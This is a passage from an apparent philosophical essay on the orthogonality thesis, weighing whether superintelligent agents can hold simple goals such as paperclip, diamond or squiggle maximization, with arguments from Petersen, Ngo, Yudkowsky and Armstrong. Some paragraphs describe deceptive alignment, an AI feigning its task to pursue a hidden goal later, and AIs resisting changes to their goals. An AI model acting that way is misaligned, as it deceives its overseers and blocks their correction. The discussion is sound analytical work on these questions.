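His most interesting reason is that there may be no sharp line between beliefs and desires. Perhaps a superintelligence learns one very complex function from actions to values, and how much of that complexity we assign to its goal is largely arbitrary. Suppose a machine is indifferent between winning a clip if a coin lands heads and winning a clip if it lands tails. We could say that it thinks the coin is fair and values every clip equally, or that it gives heads a probability of 0.8 and values a clip four times as much after tails (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). Both descriptions predict the same choice.

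If the division is arbitrary, though, we are as free to put the complexity in the machine's beliefs as in its goal. We also have other evidence about its beliefs. If the machine predicts heads on half of the coin tosses, it probably thinks the coin is fair and has the simpler goal.

His 2020 paper, by contrast, argues that intelligence makes a goal's content more definite. A frog that snaps at any small dark patch might be after flies, food or dark spots, and its behaviour fits all of these. If the frog also sensed heat and smell, and moved to another pond when someone kept throwing it metal balls, "dark spots" would no longer explain its behaviour. Similarly, a machine that seeks only the sight of paperclips might accept photographs, but one that also checks for the feel of wire and the sound of clips landing on a pile more plausibly wants paperclips.

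Petersen also warns in that paper that a precise, simply stated goal would be even worse for a superintelligence to have than a vague one, because human values are too complicated to match it. The warning would have little point if no superintelligence could have such a goal. He now calls the comfort his earlier argument offered "pretty cold".

### Technical terms and the metre

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig replies that Petersen needn't have made the exception, because technical terms depend on theories too. The metre, for example, is defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If the theories behind that definition turned out to be wrong, he thinks, a machine whose specification for paperclips mentioned millimetres would have to reinterpret its goal or abandon it.

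The metre's history suggests that this worry is exaggerated. French scientists first defined the metre in the 1790s as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. According to BIPM's *metre*, a short history by the international bureau for weights and measures, it was defined from 1889 as the length of a particular platinum-iridium bar, and from 1960 by a wavelength of light from krypton. The 1960 change was meant to improve accuracy. CGPM's *Definition of the metre* (1983), the resolution that based the metre on the speed of light, gives similar reasons, citing the need for more precision in industry and science and improvements in lasers. Physicists adopted both relativity and quantum mechanics between 1889 and 1983, but a paperclip that was three centimetres long under the 1889 definition was still three centimetres long under the 1983 one.

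A small change in the definition of the metre would make little difference to a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose the specification allows lengths from 30 to 32 millimetres, and a new definition changes the metre by one part in ten million. The lower limit then moves by three nanometres. The machine may well make its clips as short as the specification allows, so the shift could matter. But it could add three nanometres to every clip to be safe, and lose only about one clip in ten million.

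However, Totschnig is right that the definition depends on theory. CIPM's *Revision of the practical realization of the definition of the metre* (2002) explains that the definition applies only over distances short enough for differences in gravity to be negligible, because of general relativity. At the Earth's surface, the effect is about one part in 10¹⁶ for each metre of height. For a three-centimetre clip standing on end, this is roughly 10⁻¹⁹ metres, more than 10,000 times smaller than a proton. A machine building a rod from the Earth to the Sun would have to consider more carefully what "length" meant, because differences in gravity would matter over that distance.

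Relativity also makes the word "number" ambiguous. If the machine wants as many clips as possible to exist at some moment, it has to know what is happening far away at that moment. The answer depends on how the observer is moving, though physicists before relativity thought there was a single answer. Two groups of factories flying apart could both count correctly and still disagree about how many clips exist now. Specifying the clips' alloy or shape more exactly wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

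### Specifying every particle

Tegmark sets a much higher standard for a well-defined goal. He says that, leaving quantum effects aside, such a goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. He points out that there may be no end of time in physics, and that if the particles reached the right arrangement early, it usually wouldn't last. Totschnig thinks there is no unambiguous way to identify particles, positions and times, so he considers the standard impossible to meet even in principle.

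But a goal can be definite without meeting this standard. A chess program's goal is to win, and nobody has to specify where the pieces should stand at checkmate. A goal needs a rule for ranking outcomes, and the rule can treat many arrangements as equally good. Tegmark worries that such a rule would have to give a value to each of more than a googolplex of possible arrangements (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), but a short rule can do that, as "count the carbon atoms" does by giving every arrangement a number.

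An actual list of positions would be far longer. If there are 10⁸⁰ particles and placing each one takes only one bit, an arrangement with no pattern would take about 10⁸⁰ bits to describe. The goal of producing that arrangement would be extremely precise but also extremely complex.

Tegmark's claim that goals about physical quantities are "guaranteed to remain truly well-defined" seems too strong, even for his own examples. Physicists have no agreed way to define the total energy of an expanding universe in general relativity, so a machine built in 1900 with a goal about that total would have faced an ontological crisis within a few decades. He also mentions coarse-grained entropy, whose value depends on which microscopic details one chooses to ignore.

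### Five goals, from pi to serving humanity

No discovery about the world can change the digits of pi. The thousandth decimal is 9 whatever turns out to be true in physics. A machine could get confused if it defined pi by measuring circles, because the ratio is different on a curved surface. On a globe, the equator is a circle around the North Pole, and the path across it through the pole is half as long as the equator itself, so the ratio is 2. But the machine can use a formula instead, such as

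$$\pi = 4\left(1-\frac13+\frac15-\frac17+\cdots\right)$$

and then the shape of space makes no difference.

However, the thousandth decimal is also 9 whatever the machine does, so the machine has nothing to achieve until its goal mentions something physical, such as calculating or storing the digits. Discoveries can then raise questions about what the goal means. Does a digit count if the machine has stored it in a form that no device can read back? Do two copies count twice? If a quantum computer can hold many strings of digits in superposition, has it stored all of them? Programmers could settle these questions if they thought of them, but they are the same kind of question that Petersen asked about paperclips.

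The goal of Bostrom's sand-counting machine depends more on the world. The machine needs a definition of sand, such as the one geologists commonly use, which is grains between 1/16 of a millimetre and 2 millimetres across. It also needs a boundary for the island and a time for the count, since every tide moves some sand. Learning that the grains are ground-up coral, or that atoms contain quarks, would not change the count, but learning that many grains were clumps that fell apart at a touch might, because the machine would have to decide whether a clump was one grain or several.

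An agent that only wants to count sand gains nothing from unusual cases. A maximizer has a reason to look for them, because it will score higher by making unusual cases that take fewer resources than ordinary ones. An ambiguity that affects one object in a billion today could therefore affect nearly everything the maximizer makes.

*Diamond maximizer*, a reference page on AI alignment, gives a fuller definition of diamond with this danger in mind. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, so carbon-14 qualifies. The machine's score is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, measured along each atom's own path through spacetime. Observers moving at different velocities agree on that time, so the definition avoids the problem of counting how many clips exist now.

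Discovering that protons contain quarks wouldn't force the machine to reinterpret this goal, as long as it could still tell which nuclei had six protons. Quantum mechanics might, because bonds come in degrees and an atom can be in a superposition of bonded and unbonded states. The page leaves the exact definition of a bond to the reader, and says any precise one will do unless it gives its highest score to something we wouldn't call diamond.

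A precise definition can still cover things its designers didn't expect. In a molecule of neopentane, which is a gas at room temperature, one carbon atom is bonded to the other four, so a fifth of the carbon in the gas counts as diamond. The machine would have little reason to make neopentane, since nearly every atom in a large diamond counts. But if it did make some, its goal would be the same as before, and its designers would have learned that the goal included neopentane.

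A world without paper would raise a question about the goal of making paperclips in the everyday sense, whereas better steel or faster factories would not. Petersen's specification removes that question, but others remain. A solid block of the right alloy, for example, contains an immense number of overlapping regions shaped like paperclips. If each region counts, the machine should cast one giant block. A more thorough search than the designers made would reveal this without any new science. The designers could fix the problem by requiring a gap around each clip, but only if they noticed it first.

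Almost any discovery about people could lead a machine to reinterpret the goal of serving humanity, though discoveries about quarks mostly would not. The machine might learn that an apparently unconscious patient is aware, that a computer copy of a brain has feelings, or that people are miserable when they get what they ask for.

Petersen proposes building a goal like this out of simple ones. A machine might get separate rewards for signs of happiness such as smiles, laughter, contented sighs and certain brain scans, with rules for trading them off. He hopes that it would then start looking for whatever underlies them all. He illustrates the trade-offs with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines scores for three things that Raiffa cared about:

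| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Each score is precise, but the scores don't form a definite goal until something fixes the weights. Petersen admits that nobody knows the right recipe, and that if the first attempt with a superintelligence fails, there might not be a second.

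### What protects a goal

A goal's simplicity does little by itself to protect it from reinterpretation. "Do whatever the letter in this envelope says" is a short goal, but an agent that hasn't read the letter knows almost nothing about what the goal requires. A goal of putting 10⁸⁰ particles in a specified arrangement takes a vast description, but it leaves few questions open unless the agent's understanding of physics changes. Simplicity does help indirectly, because a simple goal contains fewer terms that a discovery could undermine. If each term independently had a 1% chance of being undermined, the chance of losing at least one would be about 5% for a goal with five terms and more than 99% for a goal with 500.

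If a goal is close to mathematics, its mathematical part is completely safe from reinterpretation, but an agent can't act on that part alone. Precision helps with questions that the designers can foresee and state. It helps less when a discovery like relativity shows that a phrase they thought was exact has no single meaning.

A goal seems best protected from reinterpretation when its test for success gives the same result under any theory the agent is likely to adopt. Such a goal need not be mathematical or exact. The test for keeping warm, for example, gave the same result when theories of fire changed.

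Totschnig is right that goals always remain somewhat open to interpretation, because a new discovery could make any goal that an agent can act on unclear. But a goal can be open to interpretation and still be simple. The pi machine can add a rule that copies don't count and go on calculating digits, and its goal will still be very simple. Unless Petersen's doubts about superintelligences with simple goals are correct, that machine is a counterexample to the claim that no highly intelligent agent could have a simple goal.

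This defends only part of Bostrom's thesis, which covers more or less any final goal. To defend the claim that a superintelligence could serve humanity, he has to argue that a machine can keep a vague goal while learning what the goal involves, or at least settle on one version of it. But Bostrom thinks simple goals would be the easiest to build into an AI. They may also be bad goals to build in, since Tegmark says that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

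## Whether greater intelligence pushes goals towards simplicity

Petersen suspected that a superintelligence couldn't have a very simple goal. In 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out an argument for nearly the opposite view, that AI systems will drift towards extremely simple goals as they become more intelligent. He offered it in a forum post as his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking. He did not claim that he endorsed it or that Yudkowsky would, and he soon published a second post with objections to it.

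The argument ends with a squiggle maximizer. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference page on AI alignment, describes this as a hypothetical AI whose utility function values something people would consider almost worthless, such as the number of paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. Ngo prefers the newer name because people often tell the paperclip story about a machine whose makers asked it for paperclips. Yudkowsky says he originally meant a machine that developed a pointless goal nobody had asked for.

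### From compression to squiggles

Ngo's argument has three premises:

1. As agents become more intelligent, they compress their representations more and more.
2. The simplest goals are "decomposable" and broad in scope, like the goal of maximizing squiggles.
3. The goals of increasingly intelligent AIs will therefore converge towards squiggle maximization.

Ngo uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to discover patterns in the world and take advantage of them, which differs slightly from Bostrom's definition, skill at finding means to an end. An agent that recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" and a few unusual details instead of every pixel. Compression software does something similar when it replaces 1,000 alternating letters with an instruction to write "ab" 500 times. Ngo credits the idea that intelligence is compression mainly to Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. He thinks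 the success of AI models that learn by predicting their data has vindicated the idea.

A goal is decomposable if you can score many small parts of the world separately and add up the scores. You can count squiggles this way, but not matching pairs of gloves, because a warehouse with ten left gloves and another with ten right gloves score zero separately and ten together. A goal is broad in scope if it has no tight limits on where it applies. "Make squiggles in this room" is narrower than "make squiggles everywhere", but it requires the agent to know what a room is and whether the doorway is part of it. Ngo thinks a limit taken from physics, such as the region of the universe that the agent could ever affect, would be simpler to define.

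Ngo calls this part of the argument "very vague and speculative", and one commenter found a mistake in it. Ngo had suggested that an agent that dislikes risk can't add up its scores across possible worlds. But suppose an agent values any number of squiggles at the square root of that number. It prefers two squiggles for certain, worth about 1.41, to a coin toss between none and four, worth 1 on average (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2). This agent dislikes risk, but it still adds up its scores across worlds as Bostrom's formula requires. It can't add them up across regions of space, because the square root applies to the total number of squiggles. Taking a square root adds only a few bits to the goal's description, so a goal can be very simple without being decomposable.

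The third premise needs an explanation of why training wouldn't stop the drift. An AI that made squiggles instead of doing its task would earn less reward. But an AI that understood its situation might do the task anyway, to gain people's trust and pursue its real goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Many different goals would then lead to the same behaviour during training and earn the same reward. Ngo suggests that regularization, the techniques designers use to favour simpler networks, could determine which of these goals the AI has. An AI might start with goals that people liked and gradually replace them with the goal of making squiggles, without ever behaving differently.

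The same pressure could work in the other direction. If an AI's hidden goal rarely affects what it does, a network that wants to do its task for its own sake may be simpler than one that wants squiggles and has to reason its way to doing the task. Ngo himself made this point in an earlier post, *Value systematization*.

### Three kinds of utilitarian

That post describes how complex goals might give way to simple ones. Ngo defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of "simpler and more broadly-scoped values". His "values" are things an agent wants for their own sake, so they correspond roughly to Bostrom's final goals. He models the process on science, where physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as a new theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data, a new value has to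 balance simplicity against preserving the agent's existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

His main example is utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, including that honesty, dignity and kindness matter. They come to see these intuitions as approximations to good strategies for increasing welfare. Their everyday behaviour may hardly change, but they often reach radically different conclusions about unusual cases.

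Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo uses the disagreement to show that simpler definitions preserve less of our existing values. Objective list utilitarians think welfare consists of several different goods, which might include friendship and knowledge. This preserves a lot of what people care about, but someone has to specify the whole list. Preference utilitarians think welfare consists of people getting what they want. They don't need a list, but they still have to define a preference and treat a wish to count blades of grass as no less worthy than a wish for friends. Hedonic utilitarians care only about pleasure, so their view is the simplest and discards the most of what people value.

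Some hedonic utilitarians don't mind whether it is humans who feel the pleasure. They talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most happiness. If scientists found the small brain circuit that produces happiness best, the plan would be to make as many copies of it as possible. Ngo says this would essentially be squiggle maximization.

Someone who moves from ordinary morality to wanting a universe of hedonium has changed the content of their goal. They now rank a universe of happy circuits above one of people with friends and projects, which they used to prefer. So the process Ngo describes, if it happens, involves more than finding a shorter description of the same goal.

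It is less clear that many people complete the process. One commenter pointed out that philosophers who say they want hedonium may still listen to complex music and raise families. Ngo agreed that most of them aren't fully committed, but found it striking that they cared about hedonium at all. In reply to the earlier post, another reader suggested that many self-described utilitarians have a rather confused verbal part of the mind that conflicts with the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. If so, their wants may not have become simpler even though their theory has.

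Ngo also finds it somewhat worrying that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism correlates strongly with intelligence. But he doesn't say how anyone measured this, and people who enjoy abstract arguments may be more likely to study moral philosophy. Another commenter proposed that people simplify their morality because they want to reason about it explicitly, and humans can only reason explicitly about fairly simple formulas. If that is right, a mind with fewer limits would have less need to simplify.

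*Value systematization* gives similar reasons for doubt. People rarely try to systematize their taste in food, for example, so morality may be an unusual case. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more. An AI that cares about its tasks would find squiggles an alien goal and would hesitate to change so radically.

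Even an AI that cared a lot about simplicity might not choose squiggles. Ngo argues that we should measure how simple a value is using the concepts the agent already has for predicting the world. It would be strange, for example, to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. A superintelligence would still have concepts at many scales, as we do, not just at the scale of molecules. "Maximize power" or "maximize intelligence" might then be about as simple for it as "maximize squiggles", and much closer to what it wanted before. Ngo thinks "maximize human flourishing" might be nearly as simple.

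Values can also become simpler by narrowing. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and its designers then train it only in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money would earn the same reward as wanting resources, so if "money" is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. Ngo calls this value concretization, and it casts doubt on the claim that simple goals tend to be broad, since here the simpler goal is the narrower one.

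An agent can appear to systematize its goals without changing its final goal. A commenter imagined an agent that already has a perfect world model and cares about two people, Alice and Bob. If it became involved in world politics, it might find that it could help them most by improving the whole human economy. Its concern would seem to have spread to everyone, but it would value everyone else's welfare only as a means to Alice's and Bob's.

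### Ngo's objections to the compression argument

The first objection in Ngo's second post is that an intelligent agent needs to recall things quickly. In theory, you could work out all of chemistry from the Standard Model of particle physics, but this is extremely hard. People and language models therefore store huge numbers of facts that they could in principle derive from others. When they find a more compressed theory, they usually store it alongside the facts, so they need more space.

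Ngo illustrates this with a park ranger who knows a great deal about the local animals and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger could forget some of the facts and rederive them when needed, but remembering them is much more convenient. The theory organizes the facts under headings such as kin altruism and helps the ranger predict how new animals will behave. He therefore replaces compression with what he calls systematicity. An agent's representations are systematic to the extent that they form a hierarchy, in which simple ones at the top would let the agent rederive the ones at the bottom. He compares simple representations to companies with few employees, and systematic ones to companies with few competing power blocs.

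Ngo admits that nobody can yet justify the new premise rigorously, and it supports a weaker conclusion than the old premise did. The ranger still knows about foxes after learning about evolution, and an agent that found a principle behind its many goals might likewise still care about each of them. One commenter went further and rejected the idea of a general pressure to compress, arguing that simplifying a representation isn't intelligent if it makes the representation worse at its job. A machine with plenty of storage could keep the more accurate version.

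Next, Ngo considers whether goals might compress much less than beliefs. Beliefs have to match reality, and a simple theory that fits the data often predicts new data well. Goals don't have to match anything. A reader of the first post put a similar point mathematically. Let *f* be the function that turns an agent's observations into features, and let *U* be the function that scores those features. The agent's evaluation of what it observes is then

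$$U(f(o))$$

where *o* is an observation. A clever *f* might reduce a photograph of several million pixels to "dog", "ball" and "grass". But *U* can still give a different score to each of the eight combinations of those features, and nothing about *f* makes the scores follow a simple rule.

Earlier in the exchange, Ngo said that the representation of "dog" should include everything an agent needs to use the concept, such as fur, noses and barking. The same reader objected that someone walking down the street who wonders whether the thing ahead will bark needs to know little more than that it is a dog.

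His second post gives two reasons to think that goals will become simpler along with beliefs. One is that goals and beliefs aren't sharply distinct. Wanting *Y* as a means to *X* is roughly the same as believing that *Y* would be good for *X*, and even wanting *X* for its own sake resembles a belief that *X* would be good. The argument works well for means, because an agent that believes wire is good for making paperclips can test that belief and correct it. But it can't test in the same way whether paperclips are good, unless there is some fact about goodness for it to discover, so whatever improves its other beliefs may not change this one.

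Ngo's other reason is that simpler goals are useful. An agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to reconcile them will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also seek out unusual cases that don't fit its categories. If it classifies them arbitrarily, its concepts will "balloon in complexity", so it has a reason to look for principles instead. Moral philosophers face the same choice when a theory leads to a conclusion that seems wrong in a thought experiment. They can add an exception to the theory or accept the conclusion.

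This is a good reason for an agent to classify new cases by rule, as a diamond maximizer might by counting every atom with six protons as carbon. But such a rule settles the new cases without changing how the agent ranks the old ones, so it keeps the goal from growing much but doesn't shrink it. An agent with a rich set of goals would also have to give up things it already cares about to end up pursuing only squiggles.

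Finally, Ngo asks whether anything would stop AIs from drifting all the way to the simplest goals. People might stop them, using tools to inspect a network's internals or test it on deliberately difficult inputs. He thinks this is very plausible but doesn't want to rely on it. The AIs might also prevent the drift themselves. By default they won't want their goals to change much, for the reason Bostrom gives, and Ngo thinks they might even sacrifice some intelligence to protect their goals. He says this is only an intuition, but it appeals to him because it applies however intelligent an AI becomes.

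However, an agent can protect its goals only from changes it can foresee and prevent. During training, the designers' algorithm adjusts the network, and a system that doesn't yet understand its situation can't prevent these changes. If most of the drift in its goals happened early in training, the agent would later protect whatever simple goal it had already reached.

### Even numbers, the edge of the earth and air

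The longest exchange in the comments was about what "simpler" means. One critic imagined an unintelligent AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When it becomes more intelligent and learns the concept "even", it can represent its goal as choosing an even number, which takes fewer bits. For example, storing a yes or no for each of the ten numbers would take ten bits, while picking "even" out of 16 concepts would take four. But the AI still accepts and rejects the same numbers. The critic concluded that Ngo's argument shows only that an intelligent agent finds shorter codes for nearly everything, and gives no reason to think that it moves towards a simpler goal.

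For the numbers from 1 to 10 this is clearly right, and it is the reverse of the mistake of treating a longer code as a more complicated goal. The example becomes less clear if someone offers the AI the number 12, which is even but not on the list. An AI that kept only the rule "even" will accept 12, while one that wanted to stay closer to the original could store "even and no more than 10" for a few extra bits. A shorter code can therefore change what an agent does in new situations, even if it makes no difference in the old ones.

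Ngo answered with a goal that is harder to translate into modern terms. Suppose someone in the past believed the earth was flat and wanted to reach its edge. To represent that goal faithfully today, you would have to imagine a world where known physics is wrong, all photographs from space are fakes and a massive conspiracy runs the government. Ngo thinks that whatever pushes us towards simpler theories also pushes us away from such complicated constructions. We would adapt the goal to something simple in modern terms, such as going into space, reaching the poles or pushing back the frontiers of exploration.

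Here the content of the goal changes. An explorer standing at the South Pole has succeeded on one of these readings and failed on another. Several old goals could turn into the same new one. Someone who had wanted to touch the stars might also settle for going into space, and nobody could tell from the new goal which old one it came from. The critic accepted that a new ontology might merge some previously separate ideas but, unlike Ngo, still expected that translating the new goal back into the old terms would give almost the original goal.

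The pressure to adapt may be weak, because an agent can keep an old goal by storing enough of its old world model to make sense of it. The storage needed has a fixed upper limit if a procedure of fixed length can translate between the old model and the new one. A flat-earth model takes little storage, and readers of fantasy novels easily keep similar models in mind. The would-be explorer's real difficulty is that the earth has no edge to travel to. That might well lead a person to take up a new project, but it is a different reason from the one Ngo gives.

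Ngo's other example is air, which people once thought was a basic substance. We now know it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. An agent whose goal was about air could adopt this as its definition, but it would then have to decide what to do if the proportions were slightly off, or the pressure very different. To avoid these decisions, it might change its goal to one about gas in general. Later it might find that "gas" is a messy concept too, and have to change its goal again.

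An agent that made this change would be satisfied with a room full of helium, which it would previously have rejected. A person who wanted air in order to breathe would never make the change, because helium would suffocate them. Their final goal was to stay alive, and learning chemistry would help them specify more exactly which mixtures they could breathe. Ngo's example needs an agent that wants air for its own sake and would rather stop distinguishing air from helium than specify a range of acceptable mixtures. The range might take a few dozen bits, so saving space is a weak reason to switch for a machine that stores billions of numbers. An agent that cared about simplicity for some other reason might still switch.

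The critic also said that their own moral goals were definitely not simpler than in childhood, and that each time they had grown wiser they had come to appreciate more of the detail in what they cared about. They added that if people's goals were simplifying all the time, human desires would change more over short periods than they do. Ngo reported that his own mind often tries very hard to simplify his moral goals. Both reports may be accurate, since people could easily differ in how much they value simplicity.

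### Yudkowsky's odds on squiggles

Yudkowsky replied to Ngo's first post that his own argument about the danger depends on squiggles having no value, even from a very broad-minded point of view. He said they don't need to be small or simple, and could just as well be giant mechanical clocks.

He did give a reason to expect agents to make small things. Under many utility functions, each object of the right kind scores one point, so an agent scores highest by making the smallest objects that count. He compared this to people buying cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars. This explanation doesn't depend on goals getting simpler. Making clocks with 500 specified parts is a fairly complicated goal, but a machine with that goal would still fill the universe with the smallest clocks that met the specification.

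Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would primarily value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before, and guessed odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. He thought the odds were probably right to within one or two orders of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude in either direction would put the probability anywhere from about 0.3% to 97%, so his guess is very weak evidence about whether squiggles are likely.

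Ngo also asked whether such an AI's goals might be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how to organize civilization. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't shock him if they were far more complicated. Training might produce preferences in an AI much faster than evolution and experience produce them in people, and the AI might keep a significant fraction of them after reflection, though he thought the second step much less likely than the first. Alternatively, the AI's first attempt at reflecting on its goals might contain a lot of random detail that then became permanent. In both cases the complexity would come from how the AI developed rather than from how much it knew.

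### Where the two predictions conflict

Another critic of Ngo's argument pointed out that intelligent agents represent things that less intelligent ones don't. A person doesn't have a more compressed concept of differential calculus than a mouse, because the mouse has no concept of it. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compressed concept of calculus than most people, but he also knows a lot of other mathematics, so his representations may be more complex in total. The critic thought goals might follow the same pattern, since Tao seems to want to prove theorems that the critic couldn't understand.

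Each of an agent's concepts can get simpler while its whole stock of concepts gets more complex. Suppose an agent has 1,000 concepts that take 60 bits each, or 60,000 bits altogether. After years of learning, it has 100,000 concepts that take 30 bits each, or 3 million bits altogether. The description of each old concept has halved in length, and the total has grown fiftyfold. If one of the old concepts is "paperclip", Ngo could correctly say that the code for the agent's goal has become shorter, and Villarreal, in his semiotic critique, could correctly say that the agent has far more signs and relations between them, even though the agent might still want exactly what it wanted at the start.

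Tao's theorems don't show what happens to final goals, because wanting to prove a particular theorem may be one way of satisfying a much simpler wish to solve hard problems. The critic who gave the example of even numbers also noted that a richer set of concepts makes new goals possible, but these can be of any length. Having more possible goals doesn't determine which one an agent will have.

The two predictions conflict when an agent has to decide something that its old goal left open, such as whether a paperclip has to be usable. The agent should tend to add such conditions if learning makes goals more complex, and to drop them if intelligence favours simplicity. Measuring the resulting goal's complexity in a single language would show which had happened.

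They also conflict about very intelligent agents, since a squiggle maximizer is the kind of agent Villarreal rules out. Evidence that most intelligent agents end up with complicated goals would count against Ngo's third premise, but it wouldn't help Villarreal prove that simple goals are impossible for them.

If intelligence *forced* goals to become simple, Bostrom would also be wrong, because no superintelligence could have a complex goal such as promoting everything that people value. Ngo's claim is compatible with Bostrom's thesis because he says only that intelligence tends to make goals simpler. In his view, the orthogonality thesis was always about which agents are possible, and it allows for strong correlations between intelligence and goals. If it ruled them out, he says, it would imply that superintelligences are just as likely as humans to have goals about phlogiston or souls.

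## What can be built and what is likely to arise

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends the orthogonality thesis in the most direct way, by describing how to build a very intelligent agent with a very simple goal. Many later critics accept that such agents are possible, but deny that intelligence and goals would be independent in the agents we are likely to meet.

### Armstrong's argument by construction

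Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and for goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal, however simple.

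He starts with idealized agents. AIXI maximizes a reward signal, and no other reward maximizer does better by more than a fixed constant, whatever the signal rewards. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can turn the measurement into a reward, so AIXI seems able to pursue any measurable goal.

To get from AIXI to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines a similar super-agent that wants some goal *G* and tries to design a machine that would achieve *G* in our world. If the super-agent would succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though its designer isn't. Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that for some goal *G*:

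- No efficient algorithm that could exist in the real world has the goal *G*.
- A being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one, even if it wanted *G* itself.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years to do it.
- No course of reward training and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong lists seven claims like these and finds them all extraordinarily strong. But he says the others follow from the first. For example, if no efficient paperclip maximizer is possible, the super-agent will fail to design one. The list therefore shows how much a critic has to believe, but not that the critic is wrong. A commenter on a draft added that the claims sound extreme for any particular goal, but a critic needs only one goal, among a vast number, for which they are true. One such goal would refute a thesis about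 every goal, but not Bostrom's, which says "more or less any".

Another commenter pointed out that there are more ways to rank the states of the world than there are descriptions in any language, so no agent could express most of these rankings. The commenter proposed defending a different claim, that if an agent with some goal is possible, then a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. Villarreal's semiotic argument contradicts this version most directly, since he accepts that a thermostat can have a very simple goal but denies that a superintelligence can.

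Armstrong also asks which agents people could build. He notes that human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and that people will work hard at almost anything with a gun to their head. A designer could build the gunman and the hostage into one machine. The gunman would be a simple routine that measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the rest of the machine if it makes too little.

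For superhuman machines, he imagines an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, and choose the one that produces the most paperclips. The combined system would be a superintelligence with a simple goal.

Stuart Armstrong separates two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people build. "Convergence" means that the machines would all end up with one of a small set of goals, and "incompleteness" means that large categories of goals would be out of reach. He admits that his arguments work less well against incompleteness, which includes the claim that no superintelligence could have a very simple goal.

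### Whether learned concepts undermine the constructions

In a footnote, Armstrong says that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols come to stand for things in the world. He sets it aside, but the objection about knowledge applies here.

AIXI avoids the objection only because its goals are so limited. Another commenter on the draft noted that AIXI can maximize a reward or some other function of its sensations, but not the number of paperclips in the world, because the programs it uses to explain its sensations have no common list of objects in which to look for paperclips. AIXI therefore shows that unlimited intelligence can go with any goal about sensations, but it doesn't show the same for goals about the world.

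Armstrong's other idealized agent is a computer outside the universe, with unlimited power and a decent understanding of physics, that advises an agent inside. The computer can have goals about the world, but its limitation is that it starts out knowing the physics that a real agent would have to learn.

The machines with a gunman or an oracle do learn, and they answer the objection better because the part that learns is separate from the part that holds the goal. Suppose the gunman is a fixed program that counts paperclips in camera images. The rest of the machine can learn quantum physics without changing how the gunman counts. But the machine's goal is, strictly, whatever the gunman detects, so the machine might satisfy it with photographs of paperclips.

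The AI with the oracle evaluates predicted futures instead of camera images, so photographs needn't fool it. But if the oracle describes the future in terms of particles and fields, something has to translate its predictions into words like "paperclip". This is de Blanc's translation problem again, but here it arises between two parts of the machine, and a poor translation would make the machine bad at getting paperclips without changing its goal.

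Villarreal could reply that the part with the goal doesn't understand what the oracle knows, so the whole system isn't one intelligent agent. But it counts as one in Bostrom's sense as long as it finds effective means to its goal. The objection therefore applies to agents that store their goals in the same concepts they keep revising. Neural networks may well do this, so the objection could matter a great deal in practice, but the thesis needs only one design that doesn't store its goals this way.

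### Wanting paperclips and being paid to make them

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, also treats the thesis as a claim about which designs are possible. It imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for a plan that produced many. The page concludes that an agent could answer the same questions because it wanted paperclips for their own sake.

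The weak form of the thesis is only that, for any goal, there could be an intelligent agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, so pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. These aren't counterexamples to the thesis, because nobody could achieve them even if aliens offered to pay for it.

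The comparison helps with the objection about knowledge because a superintelligence working for the aliens would also have to identify paperclips in a world of particles and fields. The difficulty of translating the goal into those terms therefore doesn't count against the agent that wants paperclips. When it is unclear whether something is a paperclip, the paid agent can try to find out what the aliens will pay for, but the other agent may have nobody to ask. According to Arbital, special difficulties in continuing to pursue a goal would count against the thesis, so learning would be a problem for the strong form if it made simple goals unusually hard to keep.

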